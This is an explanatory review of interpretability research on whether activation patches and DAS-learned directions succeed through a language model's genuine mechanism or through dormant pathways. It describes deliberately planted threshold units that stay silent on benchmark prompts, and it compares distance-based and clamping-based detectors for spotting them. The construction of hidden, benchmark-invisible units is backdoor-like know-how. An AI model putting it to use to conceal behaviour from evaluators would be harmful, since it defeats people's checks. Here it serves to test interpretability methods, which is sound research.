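|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B₂ patched = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches produce the answer the researcher predicted. With B₂, the answer comes from unit 1, at a value that A₁ also produces. With B₁, it comes from unit 3, which no ordinary state activates. The total of 0.5 is the same as for A₂, so the difference isn't visible in the output.

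Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states and checking whether the effect persists. The effect disappears for the B₁ patch. But the B₁ and B₂ patched states both move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are off, so the check would also reject the B₂ patch, even though that patch never activates the dormant unit.

To show how a change can go unnoticed, they add a context value and a third answer, "C". On ordinary inputs, the network answers "C" only if the context value is at least 1.25. After the B₁ patch, it answers "C" once the value reaches 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only with context values below 0.75 would see the expected "A" every time.

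A dormant pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but not a claim that a direction can control the output.

### Training patches to stay near ordinary states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by changing how DAS trains its directions. A successful patch should give a state in which one variable has its value from the source prompt and the others have their values from the target prompt. The researchers average ordinary states that have exactly this combination of values, call the result h*, and penalise the patched state ĥ for differing from it:

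penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

They add this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual distributed alignment search (DAS) objective. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalty weights brought the patched states closer to ordinary ones without lowering accuracy. In a small network with ten classes, they applied the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables. Training on the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from their training. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on such classes.

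Grant and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the patch avoids dormant pathways, since even a small move may activate one. They also don't give a general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

Some researchers already use distance to detect patches that work through the wrong mechanism. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a patched component if its state is more than 2 units from the ordinary average in Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the states normally vary in each direction. It labels the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is also at least 10% of the original difference in scores. But a patch that works through the network's normal mechanism would also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish the two kinds of patch.

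*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats the closeness of the changed states to the originals as reassurance about its interventions. In its experiments on Gemma 3, the changed states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Interventions at other token positions moved the states about as far without having the same effect. This comparison works like a size-matched decoy and is good evidence against a general disturbance, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway that starts at the one position where the intervention works.

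### Planting a pathway

To test whether a measurement can detect the wrong mechanism, researchers need cases where they already know which mechanism the model uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding dormant pathways to the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the agreement task, the models continued "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, they continued "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

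Each planted unit reads the input x̃ to the MLP of some layer after the patched one, at the last token, along a chosen direction u:

a = max(0, u·x̃ − b)

b = (largest u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt) + δ

The margin δ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations of u·x̃. Suppose u·x̃ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and never exceeds 3.0 on the benchmark prompts. With a δ of 0.2, the threshold b is 3.2, so the unit stays at zero on every one of these prompts and the model behaves exactly as before. If a patch pushes u·x̃ to 3.7, it exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation and the unit's value is 0.5. Liu and Chen set the output strength so that an excess of one standard deviation typically moves the logit difference by about 3.

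They planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which the model's states normally vary a lot, so a patch can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half read directions along which the states barely vary, like the dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. The pathways came in four kinds:

- Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the output.
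- Hijacking pathways drive one of the model's own neurons.
- Distributed pathways spread the drive over 64 of the model's neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and cut off each neuron's value at the edge of its normal range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

To label an intervention, Liu and Chen run it with the planted pathway on and again with it off. If a patch gives a logit difference of +4 in favour of the predicted answer with the pathway on, but −1 with it off, the success depended on the pathway, and they call it a wrong-mechanism success. If the difference is still +1 with the pathway off, the patch would have succeeded anyway, but they call the intervention pathway-dominated because the pathway supplied more than half of the margin (3 of the 4 units).

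The full study covers about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-state patches, mean-difference patches of up to five times the normal size, and several versions of DAS.

### Distance misses the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen scored each successful intervention by how far the patched state was from ordinary states at the same location. They used two scores, the distance to the nearest ordinary state and a local-PCA distance, which is the distance from the patched state to a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest ordinary neighbours. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one.

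On the gender task, the two distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. On the agreement task, neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often requires a larger change.

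Distance had some use when Liu and Chen included failed interventions: the local-PCA distance scored 0.53 to 0.84 at identifying which interventions were pathway-dominated. It fails among successful interventions, which are the cases researchers cite as evidence.

Mahalanobis distance, the measure in *reward-lens*, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes, depending on the model, task and pathway. Grant and colleagues had also proposed a procedure that takes the part of the patched state lying off the fitted surface, adds it to other ordinary states and checks whether the output changes. Its results ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. A researcher studying a new model wouldn't know in advance whether to expect values near the top or bottom of these ranges.

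### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron at the last token, they record the range of values on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run but clamp these neurons, meaning that any value outside its range moves to the nearest edge. The score is

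score = max(0, margin before clamping − margin after clamping) / typical margin on ordinary prompts

Suppose a patch produces a margin of 5 for the predicted answer, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical margin is 4. The score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the part of the patch's effect that relied on unusual activity is as large as a typical margin. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing where the planted pathways are.

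A harmless divergence leaves the later neurons unchanged, so it scores zero under clamping. Liu and Chen confirmed this in a small artificial network. When they set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases, the distance measures also flagged 93 to 100% of the harmless ones, while clamping flagged none.

The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions in the language models. "Out of range" covers the silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, which push at least some individual units beyond their normal values.

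| Model and task | Local-PCA distance, all pathways | Clamping, out of range | Clamping, in range | Projection and clamping, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
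| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Clamping scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the out-of-range pathways, partly by construction. A silent unit is always zero on ordinary prompts, so clamping it to its normal range switches it off, which is almost exactly how Liu and Chen define the right label. They treat these results as a check that the method works at all.

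The in-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping alone scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. To see why, suppose two neurons are normally (1, 0) or (0, 1). A patch that produces (1, 1) keeps both within their normal range of 0 to 1, so clamping changes nothing, even though that combination never normally occurs.

Liu and Chen therefore tried projecting each later layer's activity onto a surface fitted to its 30 nearest ordinary examples before clamping. In the two-neuron example, the ordinary states lie on a line, and projection moves (1, 1) back to (0.5, 0.5). Projection raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 for agreement in Qwen. But on the gender task, Qwen scored only 0.48 and GPT-2 0.57 even with projection, little or no better than guessing.

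Individual entries in the table can be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 experiment on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping's advantage over local-PCA distance on out-of-range pathways is large enough to remain despite this variation, and it appeared with every random seed in the three larger models.

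### How DAS exploits planted pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. The table shows the percentage of its successes that were pathway-dominated:

| Model | Gender, out of range | Gender, in range | Agreement, out of range | Agreement, in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 | 18 |
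| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 | 38 |

With out-of-range pathways on the gender task, 81 to 100% of the successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. A researcher would have learned almost nothing from a high DAS success rate about how these models normally choose between "he" and "she". The shares were lower on the agreement task, where the models' own signal is strong and a shortcut would improve DAS's results less.

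These percentages depend on how strong Liu and Chen made the pathways. They support Makelov and colleagues' concern by showing that DAS will use a convenient dormant pathway if one exists, but they can't show how often trained networks contain one.

Scaling up a patch can activate a pathway that was absent when the patch direction was trained. Liu and Chen took DAS directions from the unmodified models, planted the pathways, and then applied the directions at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. In the Pythia models, 39 to 63% of the successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated when the pathways were out of range.

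Another version excluded the 32 directions along which the states vary most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. This should remove most of the genuine signal. With out-of-range pathways, this restricted DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of gender examples, and 76 to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

Liu and Chen reduced the problem in GPT-2 by adding a penalty to DAS training. It penalises later MLP activity for its distance from ordinary activity with the intended answer, whereas Grant and colleagues' penalty acts on the patched state. On the gender task with out-of-range pathways, Liu and Chen's penalty cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But it did not fix restricted DAS, where 92–100% of the remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. When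 a search can't use the genuine signal, the penalty may lower its success rate without making the remaining successes trustworthy.

### How common the problem is in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if its score was above 1, meaning clamping removed more than a typical margin. With whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task, and in most cases none were.

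Restricted DAS gave the same result in Pythia-6.9B. It succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when it excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction. None of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. The more likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than the researchers excluded, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

The 2,232 successes are weaker evidence than 2,232 independent successes would be, because many came from the same trained direction. There were 36 experimental settings, apparently with one direction each. If each direction counts as one observation, finding no suspicious cases in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

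Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 restricted-DAS successes (32%) were suspicious when the search excluded the direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 (30%) were suspicious when it excluded the top four. On the gender task, the shares were 14% and 12% respectively. All these cases came from patches to the last token after layer 20. At the same location, whole-state and mean-difference patching produced no suspicious cases, and ordinary DAS produced 2 among 808 successes.

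Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism. The patches pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual values rather than switching on silent ones. Clamping can also exaggerate a patch's reliance on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamp itself. The evidence is also narrow because restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of agreement examples in Qwen, so the suspicious cases make up about 2% of attempts. They come from one location and three random seeds, which probably means no more than three trained directions for each setting.

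In the positive control, which used models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The clean results therefore suggest that standard interventions on these tasks rarely rely on neurons far outside their normal range, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The experiments give almost no information about unusual combinations of ordinary values, and they don't cover pathways through attention or through tokens other than the last.

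Much of the remaining problem may lie in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 locations in unmodified models. At 4,300 of them, DAS changed the output, but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched another part of the sentence. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 75% of the total DAS effect at these 4,300 locations.

This rate of nearly a quarter is consistent with Liu and Chen's figure of under 1% because the studies count different things. Tanyel and Ayvaz count any clear effect, and the median effect was 0.04 T, where T is the effect of replacing the whole prompt. A patch has to move the output by about half of T to change the answer in a typical pair of prompts, and nine in ten of these effects were below 0.43 T. Learned directions therefore often have small effects that the network doesn't produce itself, but those effects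 are rarely large enough to create a false success on their own.

A false success can also occur without a dormant unit. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a language model that chooses "is" or "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, and that also represents the subject's gender. A direction that mixes number and gender can make it seem that gender controls the verb.

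Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman" and affects nothing later. The second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural and determines the verb. "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (2, −1). Patching from the woman prompt into the man prompt along the direction (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two coordinates, adds (2, 2) and gives (0, 1). The model now writes "are", although both subjects are singular. The second coordinate has its normal plural value, so clamping the later neurons would not reveal the error.

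Sutter and colleagues report that DAS, using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, found such features in trained models on agreement and two-digit addition. In the numerical example, whole-state patching would expose the error. Copying the full state from the woman prompt gives (2, −1), and the model still outputs "is".
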